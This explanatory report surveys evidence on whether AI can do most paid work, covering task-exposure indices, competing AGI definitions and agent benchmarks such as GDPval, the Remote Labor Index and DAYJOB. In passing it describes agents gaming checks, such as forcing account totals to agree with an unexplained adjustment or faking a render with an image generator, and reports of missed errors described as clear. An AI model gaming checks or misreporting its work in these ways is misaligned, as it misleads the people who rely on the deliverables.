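# Can Current AI Systems Do Most Economically Important Tasks? Evidence on Paid Work, Research, Social Interaction and Reliability

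## What does it mean to say AI could do most economically important tasks?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems built on language models, which learn from very large collections of text, now write software, analyse data, draft documents and answer customers. Some researchers and companies measure their progress against human work, and a common claim is that AI could already, in principle, do most economically important tasks. Whether that is true depends a good deal on the meaning of "in principle" and on what one counts to reach "most".

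### Tasks, jobs and tests

A task is a bounded piece of work with a result that someone can judge, such as reconciling last month's accounts. A job is a bundle of many tasks, plus the duty to decide which to do. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) traces this way of analysing work to a 2003 paper by the economist David Autor and two co-authors. Autor's group found that American work shifted away from routine tasks between 1960 and 1998, and that nearly all of the shift came from changes in the work done within occupations.

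Reading a claim about tasks as a claim about jobs is therefore risky. According to *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026), when the economists Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn accounted for the mix of tasks within each occupation, the share of jobs at high risk of automation fell to 9–14% across OECD countries. Averages over tasks can also mislead. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) points out that two occupations with the same average can fare differently if the automatable tasks form a chain in one of them, or if one task that is hard to automate holds up the rest.

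Most research on the subject takes its list of tasks from O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that lists some 18,800 tasks across about 900 occupations. An O\*NET task is an ongoing duty, such as writing prose, so a test can only include one instance of it, such as writing one chapter.

The systems under test are mostly agents, which are language models that work in steps with tools such as a browser, a terminal or files, without a person directing each step. The software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions is called the harness, and the same model can score differently in different harnesses. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. When software can't check a result, graders mark it against a list of criteria called a rubric. A human baseline is the performance of people on the same tasks, and it depends heavily on which people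 are tested.

*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) shows how these parts fit together. The researchers turned O\*NET tasks into workplace requests, ran the model Kimi-k2.5 in a harness made by OpenAI, and had a language model grade each attempt with rubrics for completing the workflow and for sticking to what the tools returned. They ran the scenarios both with the agent working alone and with a simulated user answering its questions and steering it. A good score with the simulated user is evidence about assisted work, not evidence that the agent can manage without help.

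### Four meanings of "in principle"

Suppose an accountant spends three hours each month reconciling a company's books. She compares the ledger with the bank statement, explains each difference (a payment in transit, a fee nobody recorded, an invoice someone paid twice) and posts the corrections.

Now the accountant gets a language model that matches the easy lines and drafts the explanations. She still catches the errors herself, but she finishes in one hour with books just as good. Researchers call a task "exposed" when software can speed it up in this way.

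Suppose instead that an agent receives the files and works alone, and that each attempt has a 30% chance of being right. A failed attempt might, for example, write off a double payment as a bank charge. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. This measure is called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. So the agent can do the task in the sense that some attempt out of many succeeds, but the company must still find a correct set of books among the ten. The obvious check is whether the totals agree, but an agent can make them agree by posting an adjustment for whatever it failed to explain. Where a dependable mechanical check exists, such as a proof checker for mathematical proofs, finding a correct attempt is much easier, and one success in many may be enough.

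Employers usually have a stricter standard, that a typical unaided attempt is good enough to use. An agent that succeeds in three of ten attempts doesn't meet it.

The claim can also be about current training methods rather than current models. A developer could collect thousands of old account reconciliations with known answers, let the model attempt them, and adjust it towards the behaviour that scored well, which is called reinforcement learning. If the resulting model reconciled the accounts correctly nearly every time, current methods would be sufficient for the task even though the current model is not. Whether this approach also works for tasks that only an expert can judge is disputed.

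The same system can thus speed up the accountant and succeed once in ten tries but still fail the employer's standard, and the question of training can remain open. An agent whose typical attempt satisfies the employer can normally do the task in the other three senses too, but an agent that meets those three may still fall short of the employer's standard.

### How much work is exposed?

The best-known figures in this debate concern exposure, the weakest of these meanings from an employer's point of view. They go back to *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a study by researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania. The study counted a task as exposed if a language model would cut the time a person needs for it by at least half at equal quality. Quality counted as equal if the recipient would not notice or care about the help. Human raters and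 GPT-4 sorted O\*NET tasks into three main classes: no exposure (E0), direct exposure through a chatbot alone (E1), and exposure that would require additional software built on the model (E2).

About 15% of tasks fell into the direct class. Adding the tasks that needed further software raised the share to between 47% and 56%. By the human ratings, 3% of US workers had more than half of their tasks exposed to the model alone, and up to 49% did once the raters assumed the extra tools. When Eloundou and colleagues counted each task that needed further software (E2) as half, the share of workers was 19%.

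The raters judged task descriptions, and nobody ran the tasks. They knew language models well but did not come from a wide range of occupations, a limitation that Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged. Eloundou and colleagues also found in their own checks that the halving threshold matched fairly closely whether a model could do the core of a task. The measure therefore provides some evidence of capability, but it is still some way from showing that an agent would deliver acceptable work.

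The newest index of this kind has a similar problem with software that hasn't been built. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, MIT researchers Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) had seven openly available models rate every O\*NET task, using a description of a 2026 agent that can browse the web and use office programs, along with news and research passages about each task. After adjusting the ratings to fit observed use of Anthropic's Claude, the researchers placed 30.1 million US workers (23.0%) in occupations scoring above 0.5. The 2023 ratings give 36.2 million (27.7%).

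It would be odd if AI had become less applicable to work in three years of rapid progress, and that is not what happened. The new ratings count more tasks as directly exposed and far fewer as exposed by way of software that does not yet exist. Everything then turns on the credit that such software receives:

| Credit for software not yet built | Workers above 0.5, 2023 ratings | Workers above 0.5, 2026 ratings |
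|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 8.6 million |
| Half | 36.2 million | 30.1 million |
| Full | 74.1 million | 45.0 million |

Mouchel and colleagues stress that no data can settle which row is right. Their other choices also affect the count. Without the adjustment to Claude usage, the 2026 count rises from 23.0% to 29.9% of workers. If the models also rate without the passages and the accompanying instructions, it reaches 52.8%. Readers who see a single percentage in a newspaper should probably ask which of these choices produced it.

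Observed use of AI for a task does not show that AI can do the task competently. Somerstep and colleagues note that a task may appear in chat records because someone was experimenting, wanted help with part of it, or supervised every step. The MIT data include 1,288 tasks for which people demonstrably use Claude, but the adjusted index rates 304 of them as unexposed, mostly because the drafting Claude helps with is a small part of the work and the slow step is something else.

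The consulting firm McKinsey counts hours instead of workers, and its numbers are larger. Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues (2025), in *Agents, robots, and us*, estimated that technologies already demonstrated could in theory automate activities that fill about 57% of US work hours. The figure covers robots and physical work, and older kinds of automation as well as AI. They describe it as technical potential and say adoption may take decades. In October 2026 the firm's research institute estimated that automation could absorb more than half of US work hours by 2035, and roughly 80% in office and administrative support, as Estrada (2026) reported in *McKinsey*, an article for Fortune. Neither number conflicts with the 23% from MIT, because they measure different things.

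### Tasks, hours or wages

Whether AI can do "most" work depends on the unit of measurement, such as the number of tasks or the hours they take, even when everyone agrees on which tasks AI can do. Under the 2023 method, 44% of a massage therapist's tasks are exposed, including planning treatments, keeping records and referring clients elsewhere. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate that those tasks take up 16% of the therapist's working time, with the rest spent on massage.

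To get such figures, the researchers combined O\*NET's survey data on how often workers do each task with an estimate of how long one instance takes. No public survey records these durations, so they had a language model compare pairs of tasks and pick the longer one, then solved for durations that fit those comparisons and add up to a working day. The estimates depend on the model's comparisons, though the researchers also collected data from workers in several occupations as a check. Counting hours lowers measured exposure for most occupations and raises it for the most exposed ones. It also changes 11 of the 25 occupations at the top of the list, with analytical jobs replacing clerical ones.

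A third way to measure AI's share of work is by wages. Space Daily's *A 2025 MIT-led study mapped 32,000 skills across 923 occupations* (2026) reports an estimate that current AI tools overlap with skills worth 11.7% of the US wage bill, about $1.2 trillion a year. This estimate is based on skills, so it isn't directly comparable with the shares of tasks and hours. Within a single index, though, weighting by pay should raise the total, because high-scoring occupations employ more of the best-paid workers. In the adjusted MIT ratings, 38.4% of workers in the best-paid fifth are in occupations above the 0.5 mark, compared with 0.5% in the worst-paid fifth. An AI system could therefore do a large part of the work employers pay for while changing most workers' days very little.

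### General AI defined by work

The idea that AI should be judged by economic work owes much to OpenAI, whose 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is stricter than any of the four meanings above because the system must work largely on its own and do better than people, whereas an employer might be satisfied with a system that does equally well.

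In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) found the definition useful but incomplete. They objected that some abilities tied to intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no well-defined economic value, and that a system realises economic value only once people deploy it, which law or custom may prevent. They thought it should be enough to show that a system can do the tasks. They proposed a scale of performance levels instead. A "Competent" AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks, and an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile. The comparison is with people who have the relevant skill, presumably accountants in the case of the reconciliation. They placed OpenAI's threshold two levels above "Competent", at "Exceptional". By this scheme, AI could match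 ordinary professionals at most cognitive work and still fall well short of the charter's definition.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI by cognitive ability, with no economic criterion. An AGI must match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten equally weighted cognitive domains, including reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage and speed. The paper states that the resulting score does not directly predict automation, because it leaves out the specialised know-how that employers pay for. It uses a separate term, "Replacement AI", for AI that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical tasks. It also notes reports that OpenAI and its partner Microsoft have considered a profit of $100 billion as the mark of AGI, and objects that the iPhone earned billions without being intelligent.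 Google DeepMind has since moved in a similar direction with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which sets out a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

These definitions differ so much that the same system can count as AGI under one and not under another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) assessed a simplified version of the claim that AGI has arrived because current systems outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Based on sources from 2024 and 2025, the claim was supported only under definitions based on performance. It was undecided under economic definitions because there was too little evidence that AI was actually substituting for labour. One person did the scoring, but the point about missing evidence seems right, and a test of cognitive ability cannot provide that evidence.

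In a 2026 comment in Nature, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego made the most prominent argument that current language models already constitute AGI. Erika Johnson reported for the university that they weigh evidence in three tiers: adequate conversation, then olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving, then revolutionary discoveries. They hold that models have met the first two tiers and that the third is more than we ask of individual humans. They reject profitability as a criterion.

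Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that success on benchmarks does not entail general intelligence, and he too dislikes economic redefinitions of the term. *Turing cycles* (2026), another reply, objects that Chen and his colleagues move from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence" as if the two were the same. The distinction matters for a question about work because, even if they are right about intelligence, it does not follow that an unsupervised agent would produce a usable reconciliation of a company's accounts.

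Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, uses a definition more closely tied to work. In November 2026, after early access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, he wrote in his newsletter One Useful Thing that he took AGI to mean an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that one can do with a computer. He acknowledges that this excludes physical work, dealing with other people, and most jobs, since using a computer is only one of the many tasks they involve. Even by this narrower definition, his verdict is "almost", or "Jagged AGI", because the model still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

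Mollick's trials, which are one expert's impressions, show why the "almost" is needed. He asked the model to rebuild a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It produced a site that he thinks would have taken people months, and he found no major errors in it. But the first version was accurate and joyless, the second was childish, and some of the readings of poems ignored what Auden himself had written about them. The model did not identify any of these faults on its own, though it fixed each one within minutes once Mollick pointed it out.

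## How often does AI match professionals on self-contained paid assignments?

Mollick's "almost" is one person's judgement of one model. For a broader answer, researchers take assignments from people's paid work, have an agent complete each one alone, and ask people who know the trade to compare the result with a professional's. The assignments are self-contained, meaning the agent needs only the instructions, the attached files and what it can look up on the web.

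Two benchmarks of this kind came out in autumn 2025, with very different results for the same model, GPT-5. In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI reported that it had a win rate of 39% against experienced professionals. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, from the Center for AI Safety (a research non-profit) and the data company Scale AI, found that it did acceptable work on 1.7% of freelance projects. Both figures are now out of date, but the reasons for the gap still help in interpreting newer ones.

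### How GDPval works

Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. In each sector, they selected the occupations with the highest total pay among those done mostly on a computer. An occupation met that description if at least 60% of its O\*NET tasks were digital, with more weight on relevant, important and frequent tasks. They used GPT-4o to classify the tasks. The 44 selected occupations include lawyers, nurses, journalists and industrial engineers, and together pay about $3 trillion a year.

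Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all, based on things they had produced at work. Each task went through at least three human reviews. According to the paper, the average task takes a professional seven hours, but the median is four.

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, describes a typical example. The agent acts as an account manager at a medical equipment maker. It receives a spreadsheet of prices and a prospective client's request for a quote. It must find certain World Health Organization standards on the web and return an Excel file.

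An expert in the same occupation then reviews the request and reference files and ranks two or more unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison takes over an hour. For the main results, the researchers ran each model three times on 220 of the tasks and had three graders judge every attempt, giving nine comparisons per task for each model. The win-or-tie rate is the share of these comparisons in which the grader rated the AI's work at least as good as the professional's.

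If the graders prefer the model's quote three times, call it a tie once and prefer the human's quote five times, the model scores four ninths, or 44%, on that task. An overall score of 50% could therefore mean that a model does half of the tasks well, or that it does every task just well enough to divide the graders.

Two experts judging the same deliverable agreed only 71% of the time, with half credit when one saw a tie and the other a winner. Graders choosing at random between win and loss would agree 50% of the time. A single comparison is therefore weak evidence about a deliverable, but an average over nearly 2,000 comparisons is much less noisy. The blinding was also imperfect, because an attentive grader could sometimes guess which work came from AI. OpenAI's models often used dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

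### GDPval scores since launch

The best model at launch was Claude Opus 4.1, which won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. The older GPT-4o had a win rate of 12.5%.

Work that loses a comparison can still be good enough to use. Patwardhan and colleagues asked additional experts to rate GPT-5's losing deliverables, and the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were for work unfit for use, including about 3% for work that would have been catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis. In 23% of cases, the new expert thought the model's work was better than the professional's. If these shares hold for all of GPT-5's losses, a little under a fifth of everything it produced was unusable. The win rate therefore probably understated what the model could do for an employer who only needs acceptable work.

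But the employer still has to find the unusable fifth. Patwardhan and colleagues worked out what this costs in time. Let H be the time an expert needs for the task, R the time to review the model's attempt, M the time the model takes, and w its win rate. If the expert tries the model once and redoes the work whenever the attempt isn't good enough, the expected time is

M + R + (1 − w) × H.

Experts took 404 minutes on average to do a task themselves (H) and 109 minutes to review GPT-5's output (R). GPT-5 took between four and five minutes, about a ninetieth of the expert's time. If 39% of its outputs are good enough to use (w), the total is roughly 360 minutes, so an expert with GPT-5 is only 1.12 times as fast as one working alone. Raising only w, to 74%, would make the expert about 1.8 times as fast, with review taking up half of the total time. The paper acknowledges that this calculation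 leaves out the cost of a catastrophic mistake that the reviewer misses.

I take 74% because that was the top score on GDPval by February 2026.

GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons with professionals and tied 14%, according to Brand and Burnham. They also note that scores may drift upwards because about 5% of the tasks assume a date that has since passed. One task asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model can now look up what happened.

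Two variants of the test are better for comparing models with each other than with people. GDPval-AA, run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, uses only the public tasks and has the model Gemini 3 Pro compare pairs of AI deliverables. These comparisons give each model an Elo score, the type of rating used in chess. They include no human deliverables, so the scores cannot show how often a model matches a professional.

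The other variant, GDPval v2, is internal to OpenAI and covers longer workflows from real projects in fields such as consulting, finance and design. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest among the models tested, 6.2 percentage points above GPT-6 Astra. That difference doesn't show how either model compares with a human expert.

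### How the Remote Labor Index works

Mazeika and colleagues built their benchmark from finished work instead of writing new tasks. They recruited 358 freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past projects, for $41 on average. Most of the benchmark's 240 projects came from this pool. The projects include animated videos, 3D models, architectural plans, sound editing, browser games and data dashboards.

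Together, the projects cost $143,991 and took people more than 6,000 hours. The median time was 11.5 hours and the median price was $200. A few very long projects, the longest of which took 450 hours, raised the mean time to 28.9 hours.

The agent gets the client's brief and the input files. Judges then compare its deliverable with the freelancer's and choose one of three ratings:

1. The AI's work falls short of the freelancer's, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
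2. It fulfils the brief as well as the freelancer's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the standard for 2 and is better overall.

Three judges vote, and the automation rate is the share of projects that receive a 2 or a 3. Mazeika and colleagues had considered detailed rubrics but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards.

The judges agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% on GDPval, but much of that agreement reflects how poor the AI work was. Two judges who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. The researchers' own checks are more convincing. They re-examined every deliverable that the judges had passed, and two of them re-judged 50 randomly chosen projects and found no wrongful rejections. They expected agreement to fall as the work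 improved. With pass rates near 40%, judges voting at random would agree only about half the time, so a new agreement figure would be much more informative than the old one.

### A ring, from brief to verdict

One client wanted a version of an existing engagement ring with a marquise (a pointed oval) in place of the rectangular, emerald-cut centre stone. The client asked for a 3D model and photorealistic images in rose and yellow gold. The only input was a file with a photograph of the original ring and a table of its specifications.

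The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in July 2026, reports how three newer models performed on it. Each agent worked on a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, including Blender and FreeCAD for 3D work. When the agent had a draft, a second agent opened the files, took screenshots and compared them with the brief. The first agent then revised its work until the second approved it or the budget ran out.

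Claude Fable 5 made a much better ring than earlier models did. Up close, though, the prongs (the small metal claws that hold the stone) had a crude, rounded shape that a professional would not have left. The Center for AI Safety concluded that the ring would not pass as finished work.

A second commission shows why the judges have to open the files. The client supplied a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements, and asked for a clean plan, furniture layouts and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the bathroom, but made it with an image generator instead of rendering it from the 3D model, which was untextured and misshapen.

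AI judges tend to miss such things. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it on older models, where it matched the human pass rate of about 3%. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while human evaluators passed 8.33%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. This gives some support to rankings such as GDPval-AA, but it is also a good reason to distrust any absolute success rate based on an AI judge alone.

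### From 2.5% to 41.3%

At launch the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects and would have earned $1,720 of the $143,991. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the reasons judges gave in roughly 400 evaluations. Of the deliverables, 45.6% were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete, 17.6% had corrupted or unusable files, and 14.8% had parts that didn't fit together. A deliverable could have more than one of these faults. One agent submitted eight seconds of video when the client asked for eight minutes. In another project, a house changed its appearance from one view to the next. The few successes were mostly in sound editing, simple advertisements and logos, report writing and interactive charts.

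The best results then rose as follows:

| Date | System | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Some articles give 16.1% for Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that judges had assessed only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6%. The later figure of 15.8% is 38 projects out of 240.

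Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports the newest scores. Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% at its high effort setting, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On a set of 240 projects, 41.3% would be 99 projects, up from six a little over a year earlier, but the best model still fails on more than half.

Part of the rise comes from giving agents more time, money and tools. At launch, computer-use sessions ended after an hour by default, and producing a deliverable cost $2.34 on average. By July 2026, an agent had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor when it needed one, and the critic described above. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. The $150 limit isn't far below the $200 that the freelancer charged for the median project.

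Still, the models themselves probably account for most of the gain. Brand and Burnham report that longer time limits and more software were already in place when Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 4%. In July, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% with the same kind of set-up as Fable 5 but a smaller budget. In Anthropic's November table, Fable 5.1 scored 17.9%, less than half its successor's score. Newer models don't always do better, however. On the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.25%, below several older systems.

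It is less clear which skill made the difference. Mazeika and colleagues traced many of the early failures to agents that couldn't check their own visual work, for example in architecture and game development. Fable 5.2 does read charts better than Fable 5.1, scoring 73.4% against 44.8% on one test in Anthropic's table. But GPT-6 Astra scores 71.0% on that test and completes only half as many freelance projects as Fable 5.2, so reading images well can't be the whole explanation.

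### Why the two tests disagreed

The gap between the benchmarks widened at first. GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval but only 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, where it ran at a lower effort setting.

Much of this difference is due to the choice of work. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, and its deliverables are typically text or Microsoft Office files. The Remote Labor Index consists mostly of visual or audio work, partly because judges had to be able to examine every deliverable in a web browser. It also excludes content writing, on the grounds that AI could already do many such projects and including them would have provided little information. That is a sensible way to build a test with room for progress, but it means that 2.5% is not an estimate of the share of all freelance work that AI could do.

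On GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 48% on PowerPoint slides but only 14% on plain-text deliverables (The Decoder, 2025), so models are not simply good with text and bad with anything visual. The occupations behind each format differ, which may explain some of the gap. A more plausible dividing line is whether an agent can build the file by writing code and then check it. Slides and spreadsheets largely allow this. A character animation has to look right in every frame, and a ring from every angle, which is much harder for a program to check.

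The early tools made the agents' results worse. Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 do not run on Linux, so agents had to use weaker substitutes. In one of the two set-ups, they relied on a separate video generator that often garbled written text, which lowered the language model's score.

Task length can't explain much of the gap between the GDPval and freelance results. The average freelance project took people about four times as long as the average GDPval task, and win rates on GDPval do fall as tasks get longer. But the Center for AI Safety found no such decline among the freelance projects, where success was flat or even rose slightly with human working time. A model may be unable to transcribe a piece of music that a professional could transcribe quickly, yet finish in minutes coding or digital art that would take a person hours.

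The rules of comparison also differ. GDPval graders judge which deliverable is better, so a model can win with flawed work if the human's is worse or less well presented. Remote Labor Index judges could reject a project as soon as they found one critical flaw. Suppose a project has twenty parts and fails if any one of them is unusable. An agent that gets each part right 83% of the time, independently, will complete 2.4% of such projects. At 95.7% per part, it will complete about 41%. Real projects aren't this simple, and if the number of parts were all that mattered, longer projects should have lower success rates. But the example shows how a moderate improvement in quality can sharply raise the automation rate, and why the early scores near zero were a poor guide to how close the models were to completing projects.

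### What a high score would show

Brand and Burnham argued in February 2026 that even near-perfect scores on these benchmarks would not show that AI had automated a profession. Each assignment begins with a fixed set of instructions and ends with one delivery. In an office, people go back and forth to find out what the client or boss wants, while handling other tasks and keeping company policies in mind. The tests also include only the relevant files, with confidential and personal information removed. Brand and Burnham expected AI systems with high scores to shift professionals' time from execution to planning, delegating and checking, as had already happened to programmers.

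Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen roughly tenfold since they wrote this, but their argument doesn't depend on the scores because it is about the design of the tests. Patwardhan and colleagues found support for it when they cut the GDPval instructions to 42% of their length, leaving out hints such as where to find particular data or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. This shows that clear instructions can help a model, but the experiment tested only one model, from 2025, so it doesn't show how much they help current ones.

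Mazeika and colleagues would draw larger conclusions from a high score. They think an AI that could do all of today's remote work, without having been tuned to the test, would probably have the general mental skills to take on new jobs as they appear. They concede that even a perfect score wouldn't show how well AI does work outside the benchmark, such as tutoring or managing a project. The two positions are compatible, because a system might well have the skills for a profession before any test of separate assignments could prove it.

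The objection also applies less to freelancers than to employees. As Brand and Burnham note, a freelancer often starts with little more than a brief and a folder of files, so the self-contained set-up of the Remote Labor Index is fairly realistic for that market. A client who needs a logo or a sound edit could already get acceptable work from an agent in many cases. The client would still have to write a brief clear enough to need no follow-up questions, and to notice faults such as a picture of a bathroom with no underlying design.

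## What happens when the work is spread over many files and loosely specified?

Most requests inside an organisation are less complete than a freelancer's brief. A colleague might point to a folder, assume the reader knows the background, and ask for a memo. An agent given such a request must find the relevant facts, notice where the records disagree, and sometimes raise a problem that nobody mentioned. On most of the benchmarks that tested this in 2026, the best models finish fewer than half of the assignments, though the marking is also stricter than on GDPval.

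### Short requests, large folders

One such request comes from a firm that is about to send a new client the first reports on its investment fund. The agent must check 13 files and say whether anything should stop the reports from going out. The files include a Bloomberg data screen that gives a share price in South African cents. Someone entered the number as rand, each worth 100 cents, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears in the reports as $26 million.

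*DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes 130 assignments of this kind from the data company Surge AI, 50 in healthcare and 80 in finance. The requests average 49 words in healthcare and 81 in finance, compared with 337 in GDPval. Most GDPval tasks come with one file or none, while each DAYJOB folder holds 8 to 122 files. The company estimates that a professional would need 13.6 hours for the average healthcare assignment and 16.6 for the average finance one.

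Much of the material is irrelevant, and some of it is out of date. One patient's chart is mixed in with maintenance and fire-drill records. In a finance assignment, a bank memo gives a borrowing rate of 3.25%, but a later chat message from the chief financial officer gives a new rate of 5.25%. That message is in the folder only as a screenshot. The agent can't search the web or ask anyone a question.

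In the fund assignment, GPT-5.6 Sol found two prices that came from the wrong source and together understated the fund by $132,000. It correctly advised holding the reports back. But it did not flag the South African share price, and it wrote that nothing else prevented their release. Fixing only the two prices before sending the reports would have left a $25.7 million error in them.

An AI judge opens the finished files and checks them against a rubric, typically of about 50 criteria, and an attempt passes only if it meets every one. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 24.7% of its healthcare attempts and 23.9% of its finance attempts. GPT-6 Astra came second, with 11.6% and 21.5% respectively, and the median pass rates across the 30 configurations tested were 0.6% and 2.5%. The judge is also a Claude model, so it may favor Claude's work, although criteria such as whether a dollar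 figure falls within a stated range require little subjective judgment.

Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), an October post that introduced a tax version of the test, describes a homeowner named Anna. She moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to know whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. Under the usual US rules, she can exclude up to $250,000 of the gain if she has lived there for at least two of the five years before the sale. An agent correctly told her that both dates would qualify, but didn't mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, which would matter a great deal if the sale was delayed. GPT-6 Astra missed this deadline in all five attempts, while Claude Opus 5.5 found it in all five. But Opus told a separating couple that they weren't legally married, and based its advice about their retirement accounts on that unverified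 assumption.

The 50 tax assignments come with 1,789 files. An attempt passes if it meets at least 95% of the criteria, but the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed only 10.8% of the time. GPT-6 Astra scores 4.8% on Surge AI's *DAYJOB* leaderboard for tax.

### Emails, exports and business software

Office records also sit in inboxes, chat threads and databases. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) introduced a test with nearly 2,000 source files, including exports of more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages. Its 91 tasks belong to four projects, each spread over several simulated weeks, and call for products such as financial models and board presentations. The agent does each task in a separate run, without access to its earlier work, so the test doesn't show whether an agent can complete a whole project.

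When the test came out in June 2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5, met all the criteria on only 3% of the 91 tasks. On 31 tasks, no model scored above 50%. By early December, newer models led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* ranking. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had an Elo score of 1811, Opus 5.5 had 1796 and Fable 5.2 had 1781, compared with 1653 for Opus 5, from July. These scores combine the share of criteria met with head-to-head comparisons between models. They show that models have improved, but they don't measure how many tasks the models now solve completely.

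GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in eleven fields that the firm considers the most valuable uses of frontier models, including chip design, cybersecurity, trading, finance and law. In one finance scenario, described by the business site Under30CEO, the agent works on a mock private equity deal and has to find the facts in about 2,000 files. Under30CEO reports that when GDPx came out in early November, nearly every model scored 0% in finance and law, and the best overall score was 12%. Every field counts equally, so a model with zeros in those two would have to average about 15% in the other nine to score 12% overall.

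Scores rose within the month. On November 26, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, reported 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4% for Claude Fable 5.2. These totals are lower because finance and law tasks give no partial credit by default, and because the models' safety filters sometimes block tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (research on making AI systems behave as intended). Kan and colleagues think there is a case for counting a blocked task as a failure and a case for excluding it. A customer who needs the work done would count it as a failure. Kan and colleagues also deliberately left out fields such as government and real estate, so the 19.3% doesn't estimate the share of all work that AI can do.

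Scores are higher on AutomationBench, where agents operate business software. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) describes AutomationBench as having 600 public workflows across 47 simulated applications, with misleading records among the data and company policies to follow. A program checks the final state of the applications. The leading scores in November were 53.9% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 51.4% for Fable 5.2 and 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. In the version that Artificial Analysis runs, the score is the share of each task's objectives that an agent completes without breaking a rule. If the November scores also gave partial credit, Gemini 4 Carbon may have fully completed far fewer than 54% of the workflows.

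### Why a score of 60% can mean almost no finished work

A partial score is the average share of criteria that attempts meet, while a full pass requires meeting all of them. As with the twenty-part freelance project, if each criterion is met independently, the chance of a full pass is the product of the chances of meeting each one. An agent that meets each of 20 criteria 95% of the time has a partial score of 95% but a full pass only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 60% per criterion, its chance of a full pass is about one in 27,000 (0.6²⁰).

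Longer rubrics widen the gap between meeting individual criteria and passing the whole task. The median finance rubric in DAYJOB has about 58 criteria. An agent that independently met each one 95% of the time would pass 5% of the time, and at 99% it would pass 56% of the time.

Real criteria aren't independent. One misread price can make a dozen later figures wrong, so failures cluster in the same attempts, and more attempts meet every criterion than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, a partial score of 60% could come from perfect scores on 60% of the tasks and zeros on the rest. The partial score therefore only sets an upper limit on the share of full passes.

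On DAYJOB, many of the failures were near misses. The pass rate of Claude Opus 5.5 rises steeply as the requirement loosens:

| Criteria an attempt must meet | Healthcare | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 24.7% | 23.9% |
| All but one | 37.8% | 32.9% |
| At least 90% | 62.4% | 58.3% |

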